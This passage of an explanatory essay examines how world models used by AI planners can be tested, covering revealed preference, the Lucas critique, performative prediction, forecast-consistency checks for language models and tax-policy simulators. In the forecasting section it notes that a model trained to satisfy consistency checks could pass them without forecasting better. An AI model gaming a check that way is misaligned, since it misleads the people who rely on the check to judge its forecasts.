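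Earlier researchers disagreed about whether the gaps were large enough to matter, mainly because they estimated trading costs differently. Accominotti and colleagues show that one widely used method allows for such high costs that nearly all the gaps since 1960 disappear, including those after 2008. A parity test with such a wide tolerance would pass almost any model.

The gaps have persisted. Borner and Sorg (2026), in a Swiss National Bank working paper, attribute the one between the dollar and the Swiss franc to demand for dollars and limits on dealers' balance sheets. The result now also depends on which interest rate is used. Du, Keerati and Schreger (2025), in *Decoupling Dollar and Treasury Privilege*, report that parity calculated from bank rates still shows investors paying extra for dollars, but parity calculated from government bonds no longer shows them paying extra for US government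 bonds.

A better model would predict the gap instead of assuming it away. Shin (2026), in *A Three-Variable Benchmark for Post-GFC Covered Interest Parity Deviations*, does this for government bonds in eleven currencies, using an index of financial conditions, the strength of the dollar and the slope of American interest rates. These three publicly available measures accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation within each series, and for about half in years left out of the estimation. Shin doesn't claim that they cause the gaps, but gaps this predictable are not just noise around a law that holds on average.

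### Choices that contradict each other

For individual shoppers, the corresponding restriction is consistency. Consider someone who buys apples and bread in two different weeks:

| | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Bought | Cost of 1 apple and 2 loaves | Cost of 2 apples and 1 loaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £1 | £2 | 1 apple, 2 loaves | £5 | £4 |
| Week 2 | £2 | £1 | 2 apples, 1 loaf | £4 | £5 |

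In week 1, the shopper paid £5 for one apple and two loaves when the other basket cost £4. Economists infer that she prefers the first basket, since she could have bought the other and something extra. In week 2, she bought the other basket when the first was cheaper. If her tastes stayed the same and she always likes having more, the two choices contradict each other.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference extends this idea to any number of choices. Let xₜ be the basket bought at prices pₜ, and let pₜ·x be the cost of a basket x at those prices. The basket xₜ is directly revealed preferred to xₛ if

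pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·xₛ,

meaning that the shopper could have afforded xₛ when she bought xₜ. It is revealed preferred if a chain of such comparisons leads from xₜ to xₛ. The axiom then says that the shopper must not have bought xₛ when xₜ was strictly cheaper:

if xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ, then pₛ·xₛ ≤ pₛ·xₜ.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of choices satisfies the axiom exactly when some fixed set of preferences, in which more is better, could have produced it. Usually many different sets of preferences could have produced the same choices, so a model may pass the test and still be wrong about what people will buy at new prices.

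Most people's choices contain some contradictions, so economists also measure how serious these are. Afriat's efficiency index uses a number e, up to 1, and counts xₜ as revealed preferred to xₛ only if e × (pₜ·xₜ) ≥ pₜ·xₛ. The index is the largest e that leaves no contradiction. In the example, the contradiction disappears once e falls to 0.8, because the reduced budget is then 0.8 × £5 = £4 and neither basket costs less than that. An index of 0.8 means that the shopper may have wasted up to a fifth of her money.

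She may also have wasted nothing. Perhaps she had bread left over in week 2, or a guest who liked apples. A model that predicts both purchases could therefore be right, and forcing it to satisfy the axiom would make its predictions worse.

### How often random choices pass

Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, proposed measuring the power of such tests with imaginary consumers who choose at random. Suppose such a consumer spends £5 in each of the two weeks above and is equally likely to choose any basket that costs exactly that much. In week 1, she can buy between zero and five apples. Her basket would be cheaper in week 2 only if it contains fewer than 5/3 apples, which has a probability of one third. Her week-2 basket would be cheaper in week 1 with the same probability. A contradiction requires both, so its probability is 1/9, and the random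 consumer passes 89 per cent of the time.

More choices make the test stricter. If she faces each set of prices k times, she contradicts herself when at least one of the k baskets from each set falls in the critical third. The probability that she passes is therefore

2 × (2/3)ᵏ − (2/3)²ᵏ.

This is about 25 per cent for ten choices in total and 3 per cent for twenty.

A rise in income can leave the test with no power. If the consumer had £12 in week 2, she could afford every basket she could afford in week 1, and no basket that used up the £12 would have been affordable in week 1, so she would pass whatever she bought. Household surveys have this problem when people's total spending varies more than relative prices do. This is one reason Beatty and Crawford compare the pass rate with the pass rate of random choices.

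Experimenters can avoid the problem by choosing budgets that cross often. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave such budgets to more than a thousand Dutch adults, whose average efficiency index was about 0.88. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) reports a similar experiment with the language model behind ChatGPT at the time. The model made budget decisions about risk, time, food and sharing money, and was more consistent than human participants in all four areas.

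A high consistency score is good for an assistant that manages someone's budget, but it is an error in a model meant to simulate people, because real people contradict themselves more often. The language model's consistency also fell when the researchers described the same choices differently, so its answers may have been consistent for one form of the question without reflecting stable preferences.

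### What remains testable in a whole market

A model of an economy usually predicts total purchases, not those of each person, and the totals may be inconsistent even if every person is consistent. Suppose Ann buys only apples and Ben buys only bread. In week 1, Ann has £1 and buys one apple, and Ben has £4 and buys two loaves. By week 2, prices have changed and £3 has moved from Ben to Ann, so Ann spends £4 on two apples and Ben spends £1 on one loaf. Together they buy exactly what the inconsistent shopper bought, although neither has contradicted themselves.

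In the early 1970s, the economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved a far more general result. Consider any rule that gives the excess demand for every good at every set of prices, leaving aside prices close to zero. The rule need only meet three conditions:

- small changes in prices cause small changes in demand;
- multiplying all prices by the same number changes nothing;
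- the total value of excess demand is zero, which is Walras's law.

Under the Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem, some economy of perfectly consistent people would produce exactly this demand, as long as it has at least as many people as goods. In such an economy, demand for a good can rise when its price rises, and several sets of prices can balance every market. An inspector who knows only the total demand can therefore apply the price-scaling test and check the accounts, but assuming that people are consistent provides almost no further tests.

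The theorem assumes that we know nothing about who earns what. *Testable Restrictions on the Equilibrium Manifold* (Brown and Matzkin, 1996) shows that adding individual incomes makes consistency testable again, even if nobody records what each person bought. Suppose Ann had £4 and Ben £1 in both weeks. The market contained only one apple in week 1, so Ann spent at most £1 on apples and at least £3 on bread. At week-2 prices, her basket would have cost at most £3.50, less than her £4. By the same reasoning, her week-2 basket would have cost at most £3.50 in week 1. However we divide the goods, Ann's two choices contradict each other, so no pair of consistent people could have produced these figures.

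If Ann and Ben had £2.50 each in both weeks, we could divide the same goods so that both people's choices were consistent. Knowing the incomes therefore makes a test possible but doesn't guarantee that it has much power. The test still assumes that nobody's tastes have changed.

### Solving an assumed model

Many economic models consist of equations that describe how people who make consistent choices would behave together. Neural networks can now solve versions that are too large for older methods. Scheidegger (2026), in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, describes deep equilibrium nets, which output a decision for each situation. Training adjusts the network to reduce the residuals, which measure how far its decisions are from satisfying the equations, so it needs no data on what real people did.

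One of Scheidegger's benchmarks is a standard model by William Brock and Leonard Mirman, in which households decide how much of each year's output to consume and how much to save as capital for the next year. In its simplest version, capital wears out within a year and the best choice is to save a fixed share of output. If households save a share s, the residual of the equation for their choice is

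1 − αβ/s,

where α measures how much output depends on capital and β how much people care about next year compared with this one. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.9, the residual is zero when households save 27 per cent.

Suppose real households save only 20 per cent. A network that predicts 27 per cent has a residual of zero, while one that correctly predicts 20 per cent has a residual of −0.35. A small residual therefore shows only that the network has solved the assumed model. Like the price-scaling test, it is a useful check on the computation, but an inspector has to compare the predicted saving with real data to find out whether the model is true.

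### Forecasts that fit together

Some world models make forecasts in words and probabilities. Suppose a language model gives a 0.6 probability that a country will hold an election this year, and a 0.5 probability that the government will lose if it does. It also gives a 0.4 probability that there will be an election and the government will lose it. If A is the election and B the defeat, the rules of probability require

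P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B),

but 0.6 × 0.5 is 0.3. A trader who could bet at the model's own odds would profit whatever happened:

| Bet | Election, government loses | Election, government wins | No election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell for £0.40 a ticket that pays £1 if there is an election and the government loses | −£0.60 | +£0.40 | +£0.40 |
| Buy for £0.50 a ticket that pays £1 if the government loses, with a refund if there is no election | +£0.50 | −£0.50 | £0 |
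| Buy for £0.30 half a ticket that pays £1 if there is an election | +£0.20 | +£0.20 | −£0.30 |
| Total | +£0.10 | +£0.10 | +£0.10 |

Forecasts that allow such bets are called incoherent. The test resembles the one for option prices, but it doesn't depend on what real traders can do. Market prices can offer a free profit that nobody is able to take, but three probabilities that contradict one another can't all be right. The model has certainly made an error, though the test doesn't show where. The 0.4 may be too high, or the 0.6 may be too low. Raising the 0.6 to 0.8 would also remove the contradiction, since 0.8 × 0.5 is 0.4.

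*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten checks of this kind to evaluate forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. The researchers collected forecasting questions from prediction websites and generated others from news articles. A language model then combined these into sets of related questions, such as a question and its negation, and a verification step removed sets that lacked the intended logical relation. The researchers put each question to the forecaster separately, so that it could not adjust its answers to make them consistent.

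To measure the inconsistency, Paleka and colleagues imagine a trader who replaces the forecaster's probabilities with coherent ones. On each question, the trader earns the logarithm of the new probability of what happens, minus the logarithm of the old one. The score is the largest total profit that the trader can guarantee. In the election example, the trader would change the probabilities to about 0.63, 0.56 and 0.35, for a guaranteed profit of about 0.011. The example only just fails, because the threshold for failure is 0.01, which allows for small variations in a forecaster's answers each time. Giving an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6 is about equally bad.

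They tested eight language models from 2024, prompted in different ways, on questions whose answers had since become known. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This table shows the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score across forecasters. A positive number means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

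| Check | Requirement | Questions from websites | Questions from news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | A reworded question gets the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Better language models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which could explain part of the combined score's correlation with accuracy. Error rates on a general knowledge exam also predicted the Brier scores, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets of questions. The conditional check predicted the scores much better than the exam did on both sets, so it probably measures something more specific than general ability. The study tested few forecasters, and the pattern may not hold for later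 ones.

Even OpenAI's o1-mini, a model designed to reason at length, failed the negation check on more than half of the pairs in both sets. Someone who used it to plan for an event could therefore get noticeably different advice depending on whether they asked if the event would happen or if it wouldn't.

A builder could make the forecasts coherent by using the trader's corrected probabilities. Paleka and colleagues tried this with a small model, GPT-4o-mini. The model became more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved. The correction only reconciles the model's existing answers, without adding information about the world. They also note that a forecaster that answers 50 per cent to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly. A model trained to satisfy the checks could therefore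 learn to do so without forecasting any better. The researchers suggest having a second AI search for questions on which the forecaster is likely to contradict itself.

The main advantage of the checks is that they work when the answer is years away. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 sets of questions about events up to 2028, so that people can compare forecasters without waiting. But even coherent, accurate forecasts can mislead a planner. Suppose the police attend 20 per cent of demonstrations, and 30 per cent of those turn violent, compared with 5 per cent of the rest. The forecasts are coherent, because 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 gives the correct overall rate of 10 per cent. But the police may attend the demonstrations where they expect trouble. A planner that treats the two rates as the effect of sending the police will then keep them away from the demonstrations where they are needed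 most.

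## When acting on the model changes the system it describes

A planning AI's actions can make its own model wrong. Suppose a navigation app's model correctly predicts that a side road will be nearly empty at rush hour. If the app then sends thousands of drivers down that road, the traffic makes the prediction wrong, even though the model was accurate when an inspector checked it.

Acting on a model cannot make a law of physics fail. A planner may exploit an energy-generating cycle in a metabolic model, but the real cell still conserves energy. The model was wrong from the start, and a test could have shown this before anyone acted on it. A behavioural restriction, however, may hold in all the available data and then fail because of a new policy, as covered interest parity seems to have done when banks faced tighter limits.

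### A relation that fails when policy relies on it

In the early 1970s, many economic models contained a Phillips curve, a relation in which higher inflation goes with lower unemployment. Some economists concluded that a government could permanently reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that such models could not support this conclusion, however well they fitted the data. His argument, now called the Lucas critique, has three premises:

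1. The equations of an economic model summarise people's decisions, such as how much to save, produce or invest.
2. These decisions depend on what people expect, for example about prices and taxes.
3. When policy changes and people understand the change, they expect different things.

It follows that a new policy changes the equations themselves. In symbols, the usual model is

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ),

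where y is the state of the economy, x is policy, ε stands for random shocks and θ is a list of numbers that describe behaviour. Analysts estimated θ from past data and kept it fixed while they tried out different policies. Lucas replaced θ with θ(λ), where λ describes the rule that policymakers follow. A change in the rule then alters both policy and behaviour, and the usual simulation leaves out the change in behaviour.

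Lucas's explanation of the Phillips curve shows how this happens. A firm sees the price of its own product rise, but cannot tell at once whether customers want more of the product or all prices are rising. It treats part of the rise as extra demand and produces more. Only unexpected inflation has this effect. Suppose that, in per cent,

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

For many years, inflation varies around 2 per cent, and people expect 2 per cent. An analyst who has no data on expectations will find that

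unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation.

This fits the data perfectly. A planner that wants to reduce unemployment to 3 per cent therefore raises inflation to 6 per cent:

| | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment predicted by the fitted relation | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | 2% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| First year of the policy | 6% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Once people expect 6 per cent | 6% | 6% | 3% | 5% |
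| First year after ending the policy | 2% | 6% | 5% | 7% |

The prediction is right in the first year, so an early check would seem to confirm the model. Later, unemployment returns to 5 per cent but inflation stays high. Ending the policy then raises unemployment to 7 per cent until people expect low inflation again. An accounting test would not reveal this problem with the model.

The slope of 0.5 can change too. In Lucas's model, firms treat a share τ²/(σ² + τ²) of an unexpected price rise as extra demand. Here τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general price level, and σ² is the variance of the general level around what people expected. The share is a half when the two variances are equal. If erratic policy then doubles σ, σ² quadruples and the share falls to a fifth. The slope would fall from 0.5 to 0.2, so a government that often surprises people with inflation gains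 less from each surprise.

A model can also underestimate the effect of a policy. Lucas examined a well-known study of investment tax credits, which assumed that firms expected any credit to be permanent. But a government that wants to end a recession may offer a temporary credit, and firms will hurry to invest before it expires. Lucas calculated that a credit that lasts one year and returns after an average of five years would have about 4.5 times the effect implied by the study's method. He acknowledged that the ratio would probably be smaller if firms needed more than a year to adjust.

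Lucas accepted that the models of his time made good short-term forecasts. Forecasters achieved this partly by re-estimating their equations often and adjusting the constants after a run of errors. Such corrections keep the next forecast accurate but don't help predict what would happen under a different policy. A good forecasting record is therefore weak evidence that a planner can rely on a model.

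He still thought prediction was possible when policymakers follow a rule that people know, because an analyst can then work out what people will expect and how they will respond. Responses to a series of unexplained decisions are much harder to predict, and people might face such a series from a planning AI that recalculated its policy every day.

### How large the shifts are

The critique implies that behaviour will change but not by how much. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, measured the size of the change in simulated economies where people anticipate the central bank's policy. Halfway through each simulation, the bank changed its rule for setting interest rates by about as much as the US Federal Reserve had around 1980. Rudebusch then fitted a model without expectations to the simulated data and tested whether its coefficients differed between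 the two halves.

When there is no change, the test falsely detects one about 5 per cent of the time. In the economies with expectations, it typically detected a change about 6 per cent of the time, and never more than 15.8 per cent. The coefficients also changed little. When Rudebusch made spending about twice as sensitive to interest rates, the highest detection rate rose to 45.4 per cent. He concluded that the critique had mattered little for past changes in monetary policy, but warned against using such models for policies outside past experience.

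Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, replied that the test had too little power. It assumes that the model's random errors are equally large before and after the change, but a new policy can alter the size of the errors as well. They simulated a central bank that at first responded weakly to inflation and then strongly, and compared the usual test with one that allows for different errors. The table shows how often each test detected a change in the equation for inflation:

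| Simulation | Usual test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| Weak response, then strong | 9% | 45% |
| The same change, with about twice as much data | 19% | 78% |
| Strong response, then stronger | 10% | 23% |

The last row is closer to Rudebusch's simulations, which left out the weakest responses to inflation because those responses would have made his economies unstable. So the two papers disagree partly about the test and partly about how much policy had changed. Even the corrected test detected a change in the output equation at most 17 per cent of the time in these three simulations.

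In US data from 1960 to 2005, Lubik and Surico's corrected test found that the central bank's behaviour changed in 1980, the inflation equation in 1981 and the output equation in 1983. The usual test had found no change in either equation. The order fits the Lucas critique, but other things also changed in those years, so the dates alone do not show that the change in policy caused the other two.

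Hazell, Herreño and colleagues (2022), in *The Slope of the Phillips Curve*, used data from US states to separate the curve's slope from the effect of expectations. They found that the slope had fallen only modestly since the 1980s. Inflation dropped sharply in the early 1980s mainly because people changed their expectations about long-run policy. This resembles the example above, in which the fitted line moves while its slope stays the same.

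Many economists responded to Lucas by building models from people's tastes and the available technology, which should not depend on policy. But Hurtado found that if economists had estimated a standard model of this kind during the 1970s, with the data available at the time, its parameters would have shifted markedly and it would have behaved much like an old Phillips curve.

Past data may also contain nothing like the policy under consideration. Caravello, McKay and Wolf (*Evaluating Monetary Policy Counterfactuals*, 2026) point out that most of the evidence on interest rates comes from short-lived changes. That evidence was nearly enough to estimate how the recession after 2008 would have gone if the central bank could have cut rates well below zero, but not enough to judge what the bank could have done about inflation after the summer of 2021, because that depends on longer-lasting changes.

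Caravello and colleagues therefore used several models that all fit the evidence on short-lived changes. In some of them, the bank could have lowered inflation immediately by announcing its future policy, with little or no short-run loss of output. In models where firms give less weight to the distant future when they set prices, the announcement did not have this effect. Because that evidence does not rule out any of these models, a planner could choose the one that makes its preferred policy look best.

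### Relations that survive intervention

The fitted Phillips curve lacks a property that Trygve Haavelmo had already described as autonomy in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). A relation is autonomous to the extent that it stays the same when other parts of the system change. Haavelmo's example was a car on a flat road. A driver can measure how the car's speed depends on the position of the accelerator, and the relation may be very precise. But it will fail if the road becomes steeper or someone alters the engine. The laws of mechanics and heat that explain how the engine works would still hold.

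Autonomy is a matter of degree. In the inflation example, the fitted relation fails as soon as people expect a different rate of inflation. The relation between unemployment and unexpected inflation still holds after this change, but its slope falls if prices become more erratic. A firm's response to extra demand that it knows is real may stay the same under both changes.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned a similar idea into a statistical method. If a model predicts an outcome from its true causes, its predictions should work equally well in different circumstances. In its basic form, the method has four steps:

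1. Collect data on the outcome and its possible causes in several environments, such as different regions, or periods before and after an experiment.
2. For every set of possible causes, including the empty set, fit a model that predicts the outcome from that set.
3. Reject the set if the coefficients or the sizes of the errors differ between environments by more than chance would explain.
4. Accept as causes only those variables that appear in every remaining set.

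Suppose that rain increases the harvest, and a larger harvest lets farmers spend more:

harvest = 2 × rain + other influences

spending = harvest + other influences

We compare two regions. The variance of rain is 1 in the first and 4 in the second. The variance of the other influences on spending is 1 in the first and 5 in the second, perhaps because many farmers there have a second job. The other influences on the harvest have a variance of 1 in both. With plenty of data, we would find:

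| Predictors of the harvest | First region | Second region | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Variance of 5 | Variance of 17 | No |
| Rain | 2 × rain | 2 × rain | Yes |
| Spending | 0.83 × spending | 0.77 × spending | No |
| Rain and spending | 1 × rain + 0.5 × spending | 1.67 × rain + 0.17 × spending | No |

Only the model with rain alone is stable, so the method accepts rain as a cause but not spending. The model with both predictors is more accurate in each region, because spending contains information about the harvest. But a planner that used this model might give farmers money to spend and expect more grain.

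With a limited sample, a tester can set the method so that the true set of causes passes at least 95 per cent of the time. When the true set passes, every variable the method accepts is a true cause, because the method accepts only variables that appear in every passing set. The method may still miss some causes. If the two regions had been identical, all four models would have passed, including the one with no predictors, so the method would have accepted no causes.

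The guarantee assumes that the regions do not differ in anything that affects the harvest directly, such as seed quality. If they do, even the model with rain will usually fail, so the tester at least learns that something is wrong. The basic method can also give wrong results when a hidden influence affects both the harvest and its predictors. *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) adds that the results of any such method are hard to check with the data at hand.

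Even a correct test result covers only changes like those in the data. The fitted Phillips curve would pass on any number of past decades in which people expected 2 per cent inflation, but a single decade of higher expected inflation could make it fail. A planner's untried policy would create a new environment. If the policy gives every farmer an irrigation system, the harvest may no longer depend much on rain, even though rain was a true cause in both regions.

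### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can change an outcome even without a new policy, if people hear the forecast and respond to it. Suppose a city publishes a forecast p of how full a bridge will be, as a share of its capacity, and that drivers then fill a share

0.9 − 0.6p.

If the city forecasts that the bridge will be 90 per cent full, many drivers stay away and it is only 36 per cent full. But a forecast of 56.25 per cent comes true, because 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.5625 = 0.5625.

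In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that a correct public forecast exists under quite general conditions. The forecast and the outcome must lie within the same limits, here 0 and 100 per cent, and a small change in the forecast must not make the outcome jump. If the city forecasts 0 per cent, the outcome cannot be lower than the forecast, and if it forecasts 100 per cent, the outcome cannot be higher. At least one forecast from 0 to 100 per cent must therefore equal the outcome it produces.

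The proof does not show how the city can find this forecast without knowing how drivers will react. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that an algorithm can learn from observed outcomes to make forecasts that are right on average. This works even if a small change in the forecast makes the outcome jump, because the algorithm can choose its forecasts partly at random. Suppose the bridge is 80 per cent full after any forecast up to 50 per cent, and 20 per cent full after any higher one. No single forecast is correct, but if the city publishes 50 and 51 per cent about equally often, the bridge will be about 50 per cent full on average.

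A simpler approach is to keep retraining the model on the latest outcomes. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied when this works. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the outcomes that result from using it, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. Suppose the city always publishes the last outcome as its next forecast:

| Drivers' reaction | Successive forecasts |
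|---|---|
| 0.9 − 0.6p | 90, 36, 68, 49, 61, … approaching 56% |
| 1.2 − 1.2p, between 0 and 1 | 90, 12, 100, 0, 100, 0, … |

When drivers react twice as strongly, the forecasts never settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how far the outcomes move when the model changes. The number γ is the minimum curvature of the error measure that training minimises, and β is an upper limit on how quickly that measure's slope changes with the model or the data. With squared errors in the bridge example, γ/β is 1. Retraining therefore works for the first reaction, where ε is 0.6, but the second has an ε of 1.2, which is greater than γ/β.

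Retraining more cautiously can help. If the city moved its forecast only halfway towards each new outcome, the forecasts would settle near 55 per cent even with the stronger reaction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes methods that similarly prevent large jumps between successive versions of a model.

But a stable forecast may be a bad one. Suppose a school gives more help to pupils whom a model expects to do well, and as a result a pupil whose forecast chance of passing an exam is p does pass with probability p. The model could then forecast 0, 0.5 or 1 for every pupil and be right each time. Forecasts of 0.5 would not distinguish the pupils who will pass from those who will fail. Forecasts of 0 or 1 would be perfectly accurate, but everyone would fail with 0 and pass with 1. An optimiser that searches only for accurate forecasts would rank these two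 outcomes equally.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a mathematical example in which retraining settles on the model with the largest error. Perdomo similarly proves that forecasts can pass every test of whether they match outcomes on average, including tests on particular groups of people, yet explain none of the variation in those outcomes. This can happen even when different forecasts would have led to much more predictable outcomes.

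### Resistance to drugs and pesticides

Populations of insects and bacteria also change in response to what people do to them, even though insects and bacteria do not hear forecasts or form expectations about policy. Suppose one insect in a million carries a gene that protects it from a pesticide. The pesticide kills 99.9 per cent of the other insects and none of the resistant ones. After each treatment, the survivors breed until the population is as large as before. For simplicity, suppose resistant insects breed as fast as the others and have resistant offspring.

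| Treatment | Resistant insects beforehand | Insects killed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0001% | 99.9% |
| Second | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| Third | 50% | 50% |
| Fourth | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Each treatment makes resistant insects a thousand times more common relative to the rest. A model fitted to the first two treatments would predict that the third will kill almost every insect. As with the Phillips curve, the early results seem to confirm the model while the policy is making it less reliable.

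Penicillin use changed which strains of *Staphylococcus aureus* were common. Some strains make an enzyme that destroys the drug, and by the end of the 1940s they caused most infections with this bacterium in some hospitals. The reaction this enzyme catalyses conserves atoms and energy like any other. A metabolic model of the old strains could therefore pass every balance test and still wrongly predict that penicillin would stop an infection.

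A planner can slow resistance if its model includes natural selection. American farmers who grow certain crops that produce their own insecticide have had to plant some ordinary crops nearby. Insects without resistance survive there and mate with the resistant ones. If an insect needs two copies of the resistance gene to survive the insecticide, most of the offspring remain vulnerable. However, the planner has to know how insects inherit resistance, and often nobody knows this until resistance has appeared.

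### Whether biology has laws

In *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis* (1995), John Beatty argued that biology has no laws of its own. In his view, some general statements about living things are really mathematics, physics or chemistry, such as the conservation of atoms in a metabolic reaction. The rest describe results of evolution, which could have turned out differently and may change again.

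Beatty holds that a rule is not a law of nature if evolution produced it and can undo it. One such rule is Mendel's first law, that each of a parent's two copies of a gene has an equal chance of passing to a given child. This is usually true, but only because organisms evolved a way of making eggs and sperm that treats the copies equally. Some genes in mice and fruit flies break the rule by disabling the sperm that lack them, and such genes can spread even if they harm the animal.

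James Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, replied that a relation can support explanations and predictions without being a law, as long as it is invariant, meaning that it holds under some range of interventions. Mendel's rule usually holds whichever plants a breeder chooses to cross, so the breeder can use it to predict the offspring. Like Haavelmo's autonomy, invariance is a matter of degree.

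The two views are compatible in practice. Woodward's account explains why biological models are useful, and Beatty's explains why an inspector can't assume they will remain useful. The inspector needs to know the range of interventions under which each relation holds, and whether an optimiser might go outside that range.

### Searching for a tax policy in a simulator

One response to the Lucas critique is to include people's reactions in the simulator. *The AI Economist* (2021), by Stephan Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce, does this for income tax. Its simulated workers gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses to earn money. They have different levels of skill, and they all dislike effort. One learning algorithm controls the workers' behaviour, and another sets tax rates to improve both equality and productivity. Both keep learning, so the workers adapt to each new tax policy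 and the tax-setting algorithm adapts to the workers.

Training two such learners together is unstable because each keeps changing the problem the other has to solve. *The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier paper on the same system, therefore introduced taxes gradually, starting with a maximum rate of 10 per cent.

In a simple one-step economy, the planner found the tax policy that economic theory shows to be the best, which is a useful check because the right answer is known. In the larger economy, whose best policy is unknown, the planner did better than several standard tax policies. The earlier paper reported that the planner scored 16 per cent higher on the combined measure of equality and productivity than the best of these, which used a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez.

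The simulated workers also learned to avoid tax by moving income between periods. Suppose the tax is 30 per cent on the first £100 earned in a period and 10 per cent on anything above that. A worker who earns £100 in each of two periods pays £60, but one who earns £200 in the first and nothing in the second pays only £40. A model that assumed fixed behaviour would have missed this response. The planner's policies performed well despite the avoidance.

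The researchers then tested tax policies on people recruited online, who played a version of the game for money. The AI's policy achieved about the same balance of equality and productivity as Saez's formula, so the 16 per cent advantage seen in simulation did not appear with real players. The AI's policy did better on another measure, which gives more weight to people with low incomes. The experiment tested the simulator because real people could respond in ways that the simulated workers had not.

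But the participants played a short game after a tutorial, whereas one phase of the simulated workers' training ran for 400 million steps, so people may not have had time to discover the best ways to avoid tax. They also could not move abroad, hire an accountant, choose a different career or vote for another government. The experiment shows that the policy could work with people who had just learned the rules, but not how a country would respond to it over several years.

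Later work has made the simulated workers more like people. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to play workers whose incomes and backgrounds are based on US census data. Another language model, the planner, proposes tax rates, starting from the actual US tax brackets. In populations of up to 100 workers, the planner found policies that gave higher total welfare than Saez's formula. These workers can respond to things that a game with wood and stone leaves out, such as family circumstances. But the language models learned how people react from text about life under existing tax systems. If the planner proposes a very different system, that text may contain little evidence of how people would respond.

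## What safety claims remain possible without exact laws

Real taxpayers may react to a new tax differently from simulated ones. An inspector who doesn't know how they will react can still ask whether a policy would be safe under every plausible reaction. Safety claims of this kind are weaker than a proof from exact laws, and each rests on an assumption that needs defending.

### Allowing for every behaviour in a set

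Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing each person by a set of possible behaviours, any of which may involve chance. The verifier then has to check the safety specification against every behaviour in the set.

Take the small economy in which output is 500 and households consume 300. Suppose we know only that households spend between 50p and 75p of each extra pound, so the slope is between 0.5 and 0.75. If the government raises its spending by g, output rises by g/(1 − slope), so an increase of 20 takes output to between 540 and 580. A verifier can certify that output will be at least 530, because this is true for every slope in the range. It can't certify a maximum of 570, because any slope above about 0.71 would push output past that.

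The set can also help a planner find a better action. Suppose the specification requires output to be between 530 and 570. Increasing spending by 15 to 17.5 meets both limits for every slope in the set. With an increase of 16, for example, output will be between 532 and 564.

A planner could assign probabilities to the slopes instead, but the answer would depend on how it assigned them. If every slope from 0.5 to 0.75 is equally likely, an increase of 20 has a 14 per cent chance of taking output above 570. The same range of slopes means that output rises by between £2 and £4 for each extra pound the government spends. If every value in that range is equally likely instead, the chance is 25 per cent. Nothing in the example favours either choice. This is Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can justify a single probability, and a planner can represent it with a set of slopes without assigning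 probabilities to them.

The guarantee applies only if the set contains the true slope. If the true slope is 0.8, an increase of 16 takes output to 580, even though the proof contains no mistake. An accounting test can't detect this problem, because the accounts balance for any slope. Past data can suggest a range, but the Lucas critique implies that households may respond to the policy in ways that move the slope outside it.

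A modeller can widen the set as a precaution, but the verifier may then reject policies that would have worked. With slopes from 0.5 to 0.9, keeping output at or below 570 requires an increase of at most 7, while reaching 530 requires at least 15. No increase satisfies both, so the verifier would reject every policy.

Sets of possible behaviours for individual people raise the same problem. A pedestrian can step off the kerb at any moment, and if the set includes this behaviour, no car may pass a pedestrian at normal speed. The modeller can leave it out, but then the certificate does not cover pedestrians who step out without looking.

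### Strong and weak models in one system

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world remain hidden in the training data and the AI's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, which testers can check by seeing whether it gives enough weight to models that people have written |
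| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |

The neural networks that disagreed about whether a tax cut makes households spend more or less are at level 1. A model of an economy could approach level 3 if economists examined every equation, but the economists might all share a wrong belief about how people behave.

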